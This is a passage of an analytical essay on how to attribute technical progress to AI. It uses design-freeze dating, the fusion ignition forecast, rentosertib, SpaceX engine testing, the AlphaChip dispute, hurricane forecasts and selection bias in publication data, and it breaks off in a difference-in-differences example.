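Suppose a company announces a jet engine in 2026 but settled the shape of its blades in 2019. An AI agent that the engineers adopted in 2025 may have helped them plan durability tests or prepare documents for the regulator, but it had no part in choosing the blades' shape. A neural network that they had used since 2017 to predict airflow might have helped with that choice. A reader therefore has to check when a particular tool came into use, because some form of machine learning is older than almost any product on sale today.

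The test can only rule out a contribution, because a tool that was available before the freeze may have contributed nothing.

The dates are also easy to get wrong. A tool's public release is a poor guide to when a team started using it for a particular job. Companies seldom announce a design freeze, but an outsider can often work out the latest possible date. A chip's layout is final at tape-out unless the company pays for another round of manufacture, and a drug's molecule is final by the time the first volunteer takes it. Large products have several freezes. An aircraft maker, for example, may fix the shape of the wing years before it finishes the cockpit software.

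The same delay can make people underrate AI. If the blades date from 2019 and were developed without machine learning, that is not evidence that the AI tools of 2026 are ineffective, because their effects on jet engines may not be visible for years.

### Fusion ignition: what the designers, the laser and the capsule did

The National Ignition Facility is a laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. On 5 December 2022 it delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a target, and fusion reactions in the target released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered. The ratio of energy released to energy delivered, called target gain, was about 1.5. The experiment was not a net source of electricity, because firing the laser took about 300 megajoules from the power grid, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning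 models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

The 192 beams enter a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays burn away the outside of a diamond capsule two millimetres wide, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward. This squeezes the fuel, a mixture of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, until it is hot and dense enough to fuse. A lopsided implosion wastes energy, and a speck of capsule material in the hot centre can cool it.

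The idea of using lasers in this way was fifty years old. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) traces it from its publication in 1972, through a series of ever larger lasers, to the facility's first fusion experiments in 2010. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, for the whole collaboration, 2024) describes the many separate changes behind the next decade's progress. The scientists first made the implosion more stable, which brought the gain to 0.015. They then put less gas in the cylinder and replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, and by 2017 the gain was 0.03. Larger capsules raised it to about 0.09 in early 2021. That August, after the team had narrowed the tube that fills the capsule, improved the capsule's quality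 and shrunk the holes where the laser enters, a shot released 1.35 megajoules, a gain of about 0.7.

The design left little room for error, and the team then had trouble repeating the August result. *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain* (Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the follow-up experiments reached only 30% to 50% of that result because of capsule defects and uneven implosions.

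The December 2022 shot differed from the August 2021 shot in three ways. The laser was about 8% more energetic because of an upgrade that engineers had begun more than six years earlier. Much of the upgrade consisted of shields that protected the optics from debris, which let the facility fire at higher energy. The designers also made the capsule wall about 7% thicker to keep the fuel compressed for longer, and they adjusted the balance between the beams to make the implosion rounder.

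The longer laser pulse and the thicker capsule each made the other more effective. Kritcher and colleagues calculated that extending the pulse with the old capsule would have delivered only about 3 extra kilojoules to the implosion, compared with about 20 with the thicker one. The thicker capsule also needed the extra energy to move inward fast enough.

The first test of the new design, on 19 September 2022, released about 1.2 megajoules even though the hot fuel was visibly flattened. The designers estimated that the same flattening would have cut the old design's output to less than 0.28 megajoules. After matching their simulation to the September measurements, they calculated that a round implosion would release at least 2.5 times as much energy, or about 3 megajoules, enough for a gain above 1. They corrected the shape, and the next shot released 3.15 megajoules.

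HYDRA, the program used for that calculation, is ordinary simulation software. Before anyone consulted a machine-learning model about the December shot, the designers had a forecast that turned out to be very close.

### How the machine-learning forecast worked

LLNL's machine-learning approach is called cognitive simulation, or CogSim. As Spears describes it in *Deep learning for physics*, researchers basically train a neural network on simulations first and then correct it with experimental data. The laboratory needed such a method because its ordinary simulations could not estimate how likely a shot was to succeed. They calculate what a particular implosion should do, but real implosions vary in ways that nobody can specify in advance.

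Kustowski and colleagues describe the method behind the December forecast. The team started with about 30,000 simulations of an imploding capsule, which varied eight inputs, including the timing of the shock waves, the lopsidedness of the X-rays and the amount of capsule material mixed into the fuel. The team then trained a neural network on these simulations as a surrogate for the simulation program, because the next step needed about a million predictions, far too many for the program itself.

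That step worked backwards from past experiments. Instruments can measure how many neutrons a shot produced and how hot the fuel was, but many of the flaws that spoiled the shot are hard to observe. The team used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements. For each past shot, this produced a set of flaws that could explain the data. Expert judgement entered here too, since *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, by Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, lists "expert priors" among the ingredients.

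The team used the August 2021 shot and its disappointing repeats to estimate how often each kind of flaw occurs and which tend to occur together. In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, Kelli Humbird, one of the physicists, described the result as "a distribution of things that go wrong" at the facility.

The new capsule and laser pulse posed a problem, because the neural network had learned from simulations of the old design. The team might have had only two weeks to make a forecast, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. So the team ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adjust the existing network, a technique called transfer learning. The team then applied the usual range of flaws to the new design and calculated the chance of ignition as the share of outcomes with a gain above 1.

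This forecast had an advantage over a single simulation, even an accurate one, because it took account of what usually goes wrong. Kritcher and colleagues acknowledge that high-fidelity simulations had wrongly predicted success for earlier attempts to compress the fuel more tightly. A physicist who had seen those attempts fail had good reason to want such a forecast.

### Why the published probabilities differ

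The first public figure came from LLNL's director, Kim Budil, at the press conference on 13 December 2022. As FedScoop reported, Budil said that predictions from before the shot had given a better than 50% chance of a gain above 1. Later accounts give several different numbers:

| Account | Chance for the August 2021 design | Chance for the December 2022 design | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLNL | 17.3% | 50.2% | 2.9-fold |
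| Kritcher and colleagues | 17% | 50% | 2.9-fold |
| Kustowski and colleagues | 7% | 48% | 6.9-fold |
| Abu-Shawareb | not given | not given | 14-fold |
| Gizmodo, on the 2025 *Science* paper | not given | 74% | not given |

LLNL's account gives the exact figures, which explain how Budil could describe a roughly even chance as "better than 50%." Imperial College London's summary of a talk on the experiment also puts the forecast, made a week before the shot, at around 50%. Every account of the original forecast for the December design agrees to within a few percentage points.

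The 74% figure comes from the team's August 2025 paper in *Science*. Gizmodo paraphrased Humbird as saying that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%. The dates support this, since the team was still presenting 48% in November 2023. The higher figure therefore seems to come from a model that the team revised after it knew the result. It is a fair account of the improved model's estimate for that experiment, but the team had not predicted 74% before the shot.

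The article describes the change as an increase in accuracy, which is easy to misread. A single success is only about 1.5 times as probable under a forecast of 74% as under one of 50% (0.74/0.502). This would be weak evidence for the revised model even if the team had revised it without knowing the outcome. Forecasts of later shots are a better test, and Kustowski and colleagues say these had begun to form a validation set. Two repeats of the December experiment in 2023 had gains of 1.9 and about 1, so the large spread the team had predicted was real.

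The increases in the last column vary much more than the chances for the December design, mainly because the starting figure is small and uncertain. Lowering it from 17% to 7% more than doubles the increase, although the forecast for December hardly changes. The 14-fold increase matches neither pair of percentages, and Abu-Shawareb does not give the probabilities behind it. Repeating "AI found a 14-fold better chance of ignition" without those probabilities would be unwise.

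### Is a correct prediction a contribution?

LLNL had used CogSim for several years before the famous shot, so someone applying the dating test carelessly could conclude that it contributed to the design. *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021), for example, came out five months before the August 2021 experiment. The relevant date is when the team applied the method to this design. In LLNL's account, the designers passed their finished specifications to the CogSim team, which completed its analysis in late November, and the laser fired on 5 December. Brian Spears, who leads the laboratory's work on the method, described the same order, in which experts use traditional tools to choose what to adjust and CogSim then estimates how well the adjusted design will stand up to real conditions.

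The forecast therefore came after the freeze, and it could affect the result only by changing a decision about the shot, such as its date, the capsule or the laser settings. None of the accounts mentions such a change. Spears said that the good forecast felt like "a green light", but a poor one would probably not have stopped the experiment, because the facility had been firing shots with much lower odds for years. The forecast probably added nothing, or almost nothing, to the 3.15 megajoules.

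A smaller contribution earlier on is harder to exclude. LLNL also used CogSim after experiments to work out what had gone wrong, and those findings could have influenced the designers. The variability model probably came too late to suggest the thicker capsule, since it relied on repeat shots from October and November 2021 and the designers proposed their changes directly after the August shot, but earlier analyses may have shaped their thinking. FedScoop reports that the design team relied on traditional methods and used machine learning only for predictions, but also that the models helped the experiment avoid the previous year's pitfalls. These statements are inconsistent, and the first fits the technical papers better.

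Predicting that a fusion experiment will succeed contributes to knowledge about fusion, because the aim of an experiment is partly to understand what happens, and a team that predicted success understands more than one that got lucky. But this is different from contributing to the energy released, which is what most people would take "AI helped achieve ignition" to mean.

Forecasts can improve later results if designers use them to choose between options. Kustowski and colleagues compared three untested designs and estimated their chances of ignition at 74%, 83% and 93%. If the forecast led the designers to build the third instead of the first, and its estimates were right, the model would have raised the chance of success by 19 percentage points. Humbird told Gizmodo that the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so avoiding a few bad ones would be valuable.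 An outsider deciding whether to credit the model with a later record would want to know which design the team preferred before it saw the forecast.

### An AI-discovered drug: rentosertib

Drug companies fix a drug's design early in development. Once a company has chosen a molecule, it can change the dose or the choice of patients, but changing the molecule means starting again with a new drug. Most of the remaining time is spent on safety studies and clinical trials.

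Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is among the best-known drugs described as discovered by AI. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used one machine learning program to search biological data and the scientific literature for proteins that might drive the disease, and it ranked a protein called TNIK highly. Another program generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them before choosing one. Other researchers had already made TNIK blockers as possible cancer treatments, so the AI's part was to help connect TNIK with this disease and to propose a new molecule for blocking it.

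Insilico reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that it had taken roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to nominating the molecule. The nomination, in February 2021, was the design freeze. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so neither it nor any later chatbot can have helped to choose the molecule. Insilico was already using generative chemistry software before the freeze, so that software could have helped.

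The first volunteers took the drug in November 2021, and the company announced the main results of its first trial in patients three years later. Its timeline up to that point was therefore roughly as follows:

| Stage | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | 18 | 29% |
| From chosen molecule to first volunteer | 9 | 14% |
| From first volunteer to results in patients | 36 | 57% |

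The time the software saved depends on how long the first stage would have taken without it. If it would have taken four years, the software saved 30 months and the whole process took 63 months instead of 93, a speed-up of about 1.5. If an experienced team could have done it in two and a half years, the software saved 12 months and the speed-up was 1.2. The further trials required for approval will bring the speed-up closer to 1.

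The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, mainly tested the drug's safety in 71 patients in China over 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines, but each group had only 17 or 18 people. The investigators called for larger and longer trials, and no regulator had yet approved the drug.

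Even a complete success in those trials would not show that AI had made success more likely, because roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds anyway. It would also be evidence about software from 2019 to 2021, so the drugs that regulators approve this year are little guide to what the AI models of 2026 can do for medicine.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The same problem arose in the 1960s, in an argument over whether basic science was worth its cost. The US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what this had contributed to its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report on its attempt to find out. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, naval mines and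 a transport aircraft. They compared most of them with an older system that did roughly the same job, and traced anything new back to the research behind it.

The teams counted this research in "events", each a novel idea together with the work that tested it. One component might depend on a single event or a long chain of them. The teams identified 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research done for knowledge with no particular use in mind.

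The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned a study that the IIT Research Institute in Chicago published in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. TRACES followed five innovations back through about 50 years of research: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). Of roughly 340 key events, about 70% were research without a practical mission, 20% were mission-oriented research, and 10% were development and application.

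The methods alone could produce much of the difference, even with completely honest researchers, though each agency that paid for a study got an answer that suited it. The choice of cases also mattered, because the electron microscope is closer to basic physics than a howitzer is.

The first difference is the time window. Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War. Its final report says that directed basic research reached a weapon about nine years after its conception, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more. For a missile whose development began in 1958, directed research from nine years earlier, in 1949, would count, but undirected research from 20 years earlier, in 1938, would not, however essential it was. TRACES found that research without a mission was most intense 20 to 30 years before the innovation, the period that such a cut-off excludes.

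The second is the definition of an event. Project Hindsight looked for what was new since the previous system, so it left out anything both generations shared, including most of physics. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this in its report. It noted that engineers had learned Maxwell's equations and the laws of Kepler, Newton and Boyle at university, and doubted that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. It warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of the whole base of knowledge, but the 0.3% figure became famous without that warning.

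Both studies also gave every event the same weight. A seal on a torpedo counted as much as a new theory of guidance, although every weapon needed the theory and some would have worked without the seal. The report adds that weapons improved through many advances working together, and that the improvement was greater than the sum of their separate effects, so even a perfect list of events would not let anyone divide the credit among them.

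Project Hindsight also shows why the dating test has to place the design freeze at the date when the design actually stopped changing, rather than at the official start of development. For the Lance missile, 41% of the events occurred after development had begun, and for the Minuteman II, 60% did. In at least three projects, including Lance, officials had approved development after being assured that the necessary knowledge was already in hand, but the dates of the events showed that it was not. An outsider who took the official start as the freeze would wrongly dismiss a tool that arrived a year later.

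The choice of window and events would affect a count of AI's contributions in the same way. For the fusion shot, a count starting after August 2021 includes four main developments: the stronger laser, the thicker capsule, the rounder implosion and the machine-learning forecast. AI accounts for one of the four, or 25%. Starting in 2011 adds at least six more, such as diamond capsules and the narrower filling tube, and reduces AI's share to 10% or less. If the count starts in 2021 but lists the forecast's neural network, Bayesian model, simulations and transfer learning separately, AI-related work accounts for four of seven events, or 57%. The laser upgrade is hard to place in a count from 2021 because it began before then and finished after. The share varies this much even though the experiment is the same, and the forecast probably had no effect on the energy released.

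## Larger budgets and more tests as rival explanations

More money can produce advances even if researchers get no better at choosing what to try. Before the 2022 fusion record, for example, engineers spent years making an existing laser stronger. This seriously complicates claims about AI, because a company that invests in AI tools may also be raising the rest of its development budget. The problem arises even in AI research, where a company such as Anthropic can add computing power while its staff get more help from AI.

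### SpaceX's test programme

SpaceX's work on the Starship rocket and its Raptor engines is one of the clearest public examples of brute-force engineering. A team fires an engine until something breaks, strengthens or removes the weakest part, and then fires the next engine. The team doesn't have to predict what will break, as long as the company can afford to lose engines.

Outside observers can count many of these tests. *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor* (Alcantarilla Romera, 2025) reports 24 Raptor firings at the company's Texas test site in one week of August 2025. That rate would give about 1,250 firings a year, but testing had just increased, so the week may not be typical. One engine fired 13 times in succession, apparently to perfect its ignition and restarts. At another stand, the longest burn by a Raptor 3 rose from 152 seconds to 180 on the Wednesday and 201 on the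 Friday, although burn length depends partly on how long SpaceX chose to run the engine. Observers also saw the serial number 580 on a Raptor 2 and 24 on a Raptor 3. If SpaceX numbers its engines consecutively, it had built hundreds of the older model and at least two dozen of the newer one.

Each Starship flight tests 39 Raptor engines at once, 33 on the booster and six on the upper stage. The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops $15 billion in rush for airline-like rocketry* counts 11 test flights from 2023 to spring 2026, some of which ended in explosions. Those flights carried 429 engines, counting any reused engine each time it flew. When version 3 of the rocket first flew, in May 2026, one of the booster's engines shut down after about 100 seconds and the vehicle kept climbing, according to The Space Review. *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15*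 (Wall, 2026) reports that by late October SpaceX had test-fired both stages of the rocket for Starship's 15th flight.

SpaceX told investors in 2026 that it had spent more than $15 billion on its Starship rocket. Research and development on the rocket cost $3.0 billion in 2025 and another $930 million in the first three months of 2026. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026) gives $1.84 billion for 2024, so spending rose by 63% in 2025, while the number of flights rose only from four to five. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* notes that the company's target for 2025 had been 25. A development budget also pays for engines, ground tests and designs that never fly, so readers should look for the number of tests as well as the amount spent.

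*How SpaceX Streamlined the Raptor Engine* (Potter, 2026) reports that the Raptor 3 produces about 35% more thrust than the Raptor 1. SpaceX first fired a Raptor in 2016 and first flew the Raptor 3 in 2026, so thrust rose by about 3% a year on average. If that took 1,000 firings, each one had to add only 0.03% on average. Gains this small don't require a brilliant insight from a person or an AI. Some news coverage did, however, credit AI with part of the engine's weight reduction.

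SpaceX also made large gains before modern AI tools existed. According to NASA figures cited by SpaceX, launching on the first Falcon 9 in 2010 cost about $2,700 per kilogram, 85% below the historical average of $18,500. That was two years before deep neural networks started winning the main image-recognition contest. The saving had several causes besides testing, including the company's practice of making most parts itself. In its 2026 filing, SpaceX promotes its AI business at length but attributes the pace of its rocket development to a policy of "putting flight hardware in the flight environment as often as possible".

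A large budget and many tests are therefore enough to explain the Raptor's progress, though other factors may have contributed. Potter found less detail about the design changes than he had hoped, because SpaceX publishes no official schematics and nobody has publicly taken a Raptor apart. We can't tell from the number of firings whether AI also helped engineers decide what to test, since the number would be the same either way.

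### Separating more tests from better choices

A simple accounting rule shows how much of an acceleration could come from testing more:

progress per year = tests per year × gain per test

Suppose a team goes from 10 tests a year to 30, and the average gain per test rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. Progress goes from 10% a year to 36%, a 3.6-fold increase. (The rule simply adds the percentages. If each gain builds on the last, the figures are 10.5% and 43%.)

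The number of tests tripled and the gain per test rose by a factor of 1.2. Since these factors multiply, we can use logarithms to turn the product into a sum:

ln 3 + ln 1.2 = ln 3.6, or 1.10 + 0.18 = 1.28

The extra tests account for 1.10/1.28 of the increase, or about 86%, and better choices account for the other 14%. Using the Shapley value to divide the 26 additional percentage points gives almost the same split, 85% to 15%. If the team had also started using an AI tool to choose its tests, a story that credited the tool's choices with the whole increase would overstate their contribution about sevenfold.

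The 86% assumes that each extra test would have been as useful as the earlier ones. Engineers tend to find the obvious faults first, so tripling the tests might only have doubled progress. The gain per test would then have fallen from 1.0% to about 0.67%. If the team still achieved 1.2%, its choices had become 1.8 times better, and the split is 54% for the tests and 46% for the choices. Judgement can therefore improve even when the gain per test stays steady, because the gain would otherwise have fallen.

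A further complication is that AI may be what made the extra tests affordable. If a tool designs a test part in a day instead of a month, the team can run more tests on the same budget, and the accounting rule puts all of that benefit under "more tests". Whether the tool deserves credit depends on what the team would have done without it. With 30 tests at 1.2% as the actual result, the possibilities include:

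| Tests per year without AI | Gain per test without AI | Progress per year without AI | AI's counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2% | 36% | 0 points |
| 30 | 1.0% | 30% | 6 points |
| 20 | 1.0% | 20% | 16 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 12% | 24 points |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 26 points |

In the fourth row, AI accounts for most of the progress even though it did not improve the team's choices. Spending per test helps distinguish the rows. If the budget tripled along with the number of tests, the larger budget is the more likely explanation. If the team ran three times as many tests on an unchanged budget, something made each test cheaper. That could be AI, but it could also be 3D printing, reusable hardware or a new test stand.

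### LEAP 71: more engines from coded rules

LEAP 71, the Dubai company behind the design program Noyron, shows how software can increase the number of tests. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company took two methane-burning engines, each with about 2 tons of thrust, from specification to ignition in under three weeks. One had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle and ran stably with a combustion efficiency above 93%. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows around a central spike. It reached full pressure, but startup problems limited it to a single burn. Over 18 months LEAP 71 had fired roughly one engine a month, deliberately changing the design each time to probe the limits of Noyron's physics.

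The saving in design time is plausible. Josefine Lissner (2024), in *Test-firing my Noyron TKL-5 thruster*, says an earlier engine took less than two weeks to go from final specification to handover for manufacturing, even though the team changed the propellants at the last minute. She co-founded the company and wrote the part of Noyron that designs rocket engines.

Suppose LEAP 71 could design only four engines a year by hand but can design 12 with its software, Noyron. Even if the average test firing teaches the engineers no more than before, the company would lose two thirds of its tests without Noyron. It would also lose most of them without 3D printing, because a new design every month would be little use if each engine took a year to machine. Noyron and the printers are complementary, so the monthly firings don't show what either could do alone.

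The firings are evidence about machine learning only if Noyron learns from data. Lin Kayser, the other co-founder, has described it as deterministic and rule-based, but Fast Company Middle East's *This AI can think like an engineer* reports him as saying that it uses machine learning, and adds that it "fine-tunes itself" after each test. The same article says that Noyron is not generative AI and always produces the same result from a given specification. A trained neural network can also give the same output every time, so this consistency doesn't show whether Noyron learns from data.

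Kayser's own writing is much clearer. His essay *On tribal knowledge, LLMs and computational knowledge in engineering* (2024) contrasts neural networks, which learn from many examples, with the company's models, in which engineers have to express the reason for each design choice as a rule. If a device fails, someone has to change the rules. He argues that this approach works better than a neural network when the physics is well understood and training data are scarce, which fairly describes rocket engines.

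The company's statement, quoted in Fabbaloo's *LEAP71 to Develop 3D Printable Starship-Class Rocket Engines Using Noyron Platform*, also describes Noyron as "encoding design rules, physics, and manufacturing constraints". Noyron probably consists of coded engineering rules that people revise when tests show they are wrong. The remark about machine learning may be a loose description of those revisions. LEAP 71 could still use a neural network for some calculations, and Kayser notes that a network trained on a program's output can give quick approximate answers. But no one has shown that learned software made the engines possible, so they are poor evidence for machine learning, though they are good evidence for automating design.

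### The equal-budget comparison

The accounting rule can't show whether an AI tool makes better use of resources than ordinary software would. That requires an equal-budget comparison, in which the AI method and the best ordinary method get the same time, money and computing power. Otherwise, a company could run its AI system on a thousand processors and the old program on one, then credit the AI for gains that came from the extra hardware.

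The budget has to include training, and people can reasonably disagree about how to count it. Suppose a neural network takes 1,000 machine-hours to train and then 5 hours for each new problem, while a conventional program takes 25 hours per problem with no training. For a single problem, the network takes 1,005 hours and the conventional program takes 25. The totals are equal at 50 problems, and over 500 problems the network averages 7 hours each. A researcher with one problem and a company with 500 could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions, from the same measurements, about which method takes less machine time.

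Human effort is harder to equalise. Researchers may spend a year tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning its rival, often without meaning to be unfair. The comparison is fairer if specialists in the conventional method tune it. Both methods should also be tested on the same problems, including some that neither side has seen, and the score should measure what the customer cares about. For example, a chip layout that scores well on a quick estimate of wire length may perform poorly once engineers have finished the chip.

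### Google's chip-layout method and its critics

A long dispute over chip layout shows how hard these conditions are to meet. A section of a modern chip can contain dozens or hundreds of large blocks called macros, mostly memory, along with a vast number of tiny logic cells. The positions of the macros affect the length of the wires, and therefore the chip's speed and power use.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that learns to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn a higher score. The system places the macros one by one, and a conventional method places the small cells. The score is higher when wires are shorter and congestion is lower. Google's team first trained the system on other chip sections so that it could apply what it had learned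 to a new one. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used it in designing its own AI chips.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego then tried to reproduce the method. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they rebuilt components that Google had not released and compared the system with human designers, a commercial program and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on it also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. The conventional methods generally did better. The researchers also found that Google's quick score was only weakly related to the quality of the finished layout, and that the system received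 a starting layout from commercial software, which they thought had helped it.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not tested the published method. It had skipped the training on other chips, used one-twentieth as many processes to gather experience for the network, and stopped training too early. The test circuits also used older manufacturing technology than Google's. Google's team said that the starting layout served only to group the small cells and that the method worked without it. The critics had a reasonable answer about the skipped training, because Google had not released a trained model when they ran their tests.

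These arguments are largely about what counts as an equal budget. Google's team is right that a method designed to learn from earlier chips should be allowed to do so, and a company that lays out many chip sections can reuse the training for each one. But if the learned method gets twenty times the computing power, simulated annealing should get it too, since it can use the extra to try more layouts. A comparison that gives either method less than it needs is weak evidence of which one a chip company should buy.

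In 2023 *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper it had published and looked into the complaints. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal. In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum and let the paper stand. Google named the method AlphaChip and released a trained model the same month. The San Diego group later tested that model on more modern circuits and against a stronger version of simulated annealing. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* reports that the conventional methods again did better.

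Google's best evidence comes from its own products. Google DeepMind (2024), in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, reported that the method laid out 25 sections of the company's Trillium chip with wires 6.2% shorter, on average, than in its human designers' layouts. This is good evidence that Google finds AlphaChip useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the critics say that other software does better, not that Google's designers do. The circuits are confidential, so outsiders can't run that software on them. AI helped to lay out real chips, but its advantage over the best conventional software, given the same resources, remains unproven.

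### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A baseline is the method that a new one has to beat. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, reviewed research that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers were less likely to report disappointing results.

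They applied two rules. The compared methods should have either the same accuracy or the same running time, and the conventional method should be an efficient one for that problem. The first rule matters more than it may seem, because the user of a conventional solver can get a rougher answer sooner by choosing larger cells and longer time steps. Suppose a neural network is 1,000 times faster than such a solver, but has an error of 1% where the solver has 0.01%. For a common type of solver, the error grows with the square of the cell width, so cells ten times wider would also give an error of 1%. A two-dimensional flow would then need 100 times fewer cells. The time steps could also be ten times longer, so the solver would do 1,000 times less work and be as fast as the network at the same accuracy.

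The second rule concerns comparisons with a slow baseline. Some problems have specialised solvers that are far faster than the general-purpose program a researcher already has installed. A neural network that beats the general program may still be slower than the method an expert would have used. The network's contribution should be measured against the expert's method, since that is what the expert would have used without AI.

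The review covers papers that appeared before the current generation of models. It is a reason to distrust old speed-up figures, but it doesn't show that machine learning can't accelerate fluid simulation. Some later work avoids the accuracy problem by design. In the 2026 study *Surrogate-Newton coupling*, for example, a conventional solver finished every run, with or without a neural network's starting guess, so all the results had to satisfy the same equations. The second rule still applies, because engineers have other starting guesses that take little computation, such as the flow around the previous version of a wing. The saving over good ordinary practice could be smaller than the reported 5.8-fold, and anyone who works on only a few shapes would also have to count the computation used for training.

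### A clean comparison: hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is also a fluid-flow problem, but it already has a strong baseline. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of each Atlantic storm's path and strength every six hours. Anyone with a rival method can forecast the same storm at the same time, then check both forecasts against what the storm did a few days later. The usual score for the path is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre.

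In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts for the 2026 season's storms up to September 6. The AI model predicted the storms' paths more accurately, with errors up to 30% smaller for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

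A weak baseline can't easily explain this result, because the official forecasters are experts who can consult all the leading models. Easier storms can't explain it either, since both sides forecast the same ones. The budgets were not equal in every respect, but both sides worked to a deadline and neither could make extra attempts after seeing the outcome. The main weakness is the small sample. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same errors, and only storms that last at least five days can test a five-day forecast, so part of a season contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. The "up to 30%" figure also describes only the most favourable interval.

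The official forecast also draws on AI. The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools, as AFP (November 2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. If the forecasters rely on DeepMind's model and it is usually right, their errors shrink and its lead over them narrows. Lowry's comparison therefore probably understates how much AI has improved on what the center could do without it. Researchers could measure that improvement by comparing both the official forecast and DeepMind's model with conventional weather models, which forecast the same storms.

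Engine designers can seldom make a comparison like this. Ten groups can forecast the same hurricane, so we can see how each method does. A company that builds an AI-designed engine normally doesn't also build the one its staff would have designed without AI, so the two can't be compared. Forecasters also get many results in a season, whereas an engine programme may take years to produce one, and new alloys, suppliers and staff arrive in the meantime. The best substitute would be to give two teams the same specification and budget, let only one of them use AI, and build both designs. A company could do this several times for a small part such as a bracket or a heat exchanger, but for a complete jet engine it would have to pay for a second development programme.

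## What studies with a comparison group have found

Comparisons are easier in science and software than in engine development, because thousands of people do similar work and don't all start using a tool at the same time. People without the tool can serve as a comparison group, which the JARVIS Challenge lacked. How much the comparison shows depends on why only some people had the tool.

### Who chooses to use AI

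Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. This comparison alone does not show that AI triples a scientist's output.

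Suppose, however, that AI has no effect at all on how much anyone publishes. Out of 1,000 scientists, 900 publish two papers a year and 100 publish ten. The prolific scientists run bigger laboratories, with more data and more students who can program, so 70% of them take up AI, compared with 5% of the others:

| | Scientists publishing 2 papers a year | Scientists publishing 10 papers a year | Average papers a year |
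|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 45 | 70 | 6.87 |
| Don't use AI | 855 | 30 | 2.27 |

The AI users publish 3.02 times as many papers as the non-users, although AI didn't help them. The difference comes from selection, because people who take up a tool already differ from those who don't.

Selection can arise even if productivity doesn't affect anyone's decision to use AI. The data consist of papers, so a scientist can count as an AI user only by publishing a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do that. About 0.75% of the papers used AI. If every paper had that chance of using it, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as a user, and one with 20 papers a 14% chance.

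To address this problem, Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers. The advantage remained, and they concluded that AI itself contributed to it. But two people with the same early record can still differ in ambition or funding, and whichever publishes more will also have more chances to publish an AI paper. AI may well have raised these scientists' output, but the figure of 3.02 doesn't measure the increase.

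### How difference-in-differences works

One way to deal with selection is to compare changes instead of levels. Imagine two groups of laboratories, one of which gets an AI tool. The numbers are average papers per year:

| | Before | After | Change |
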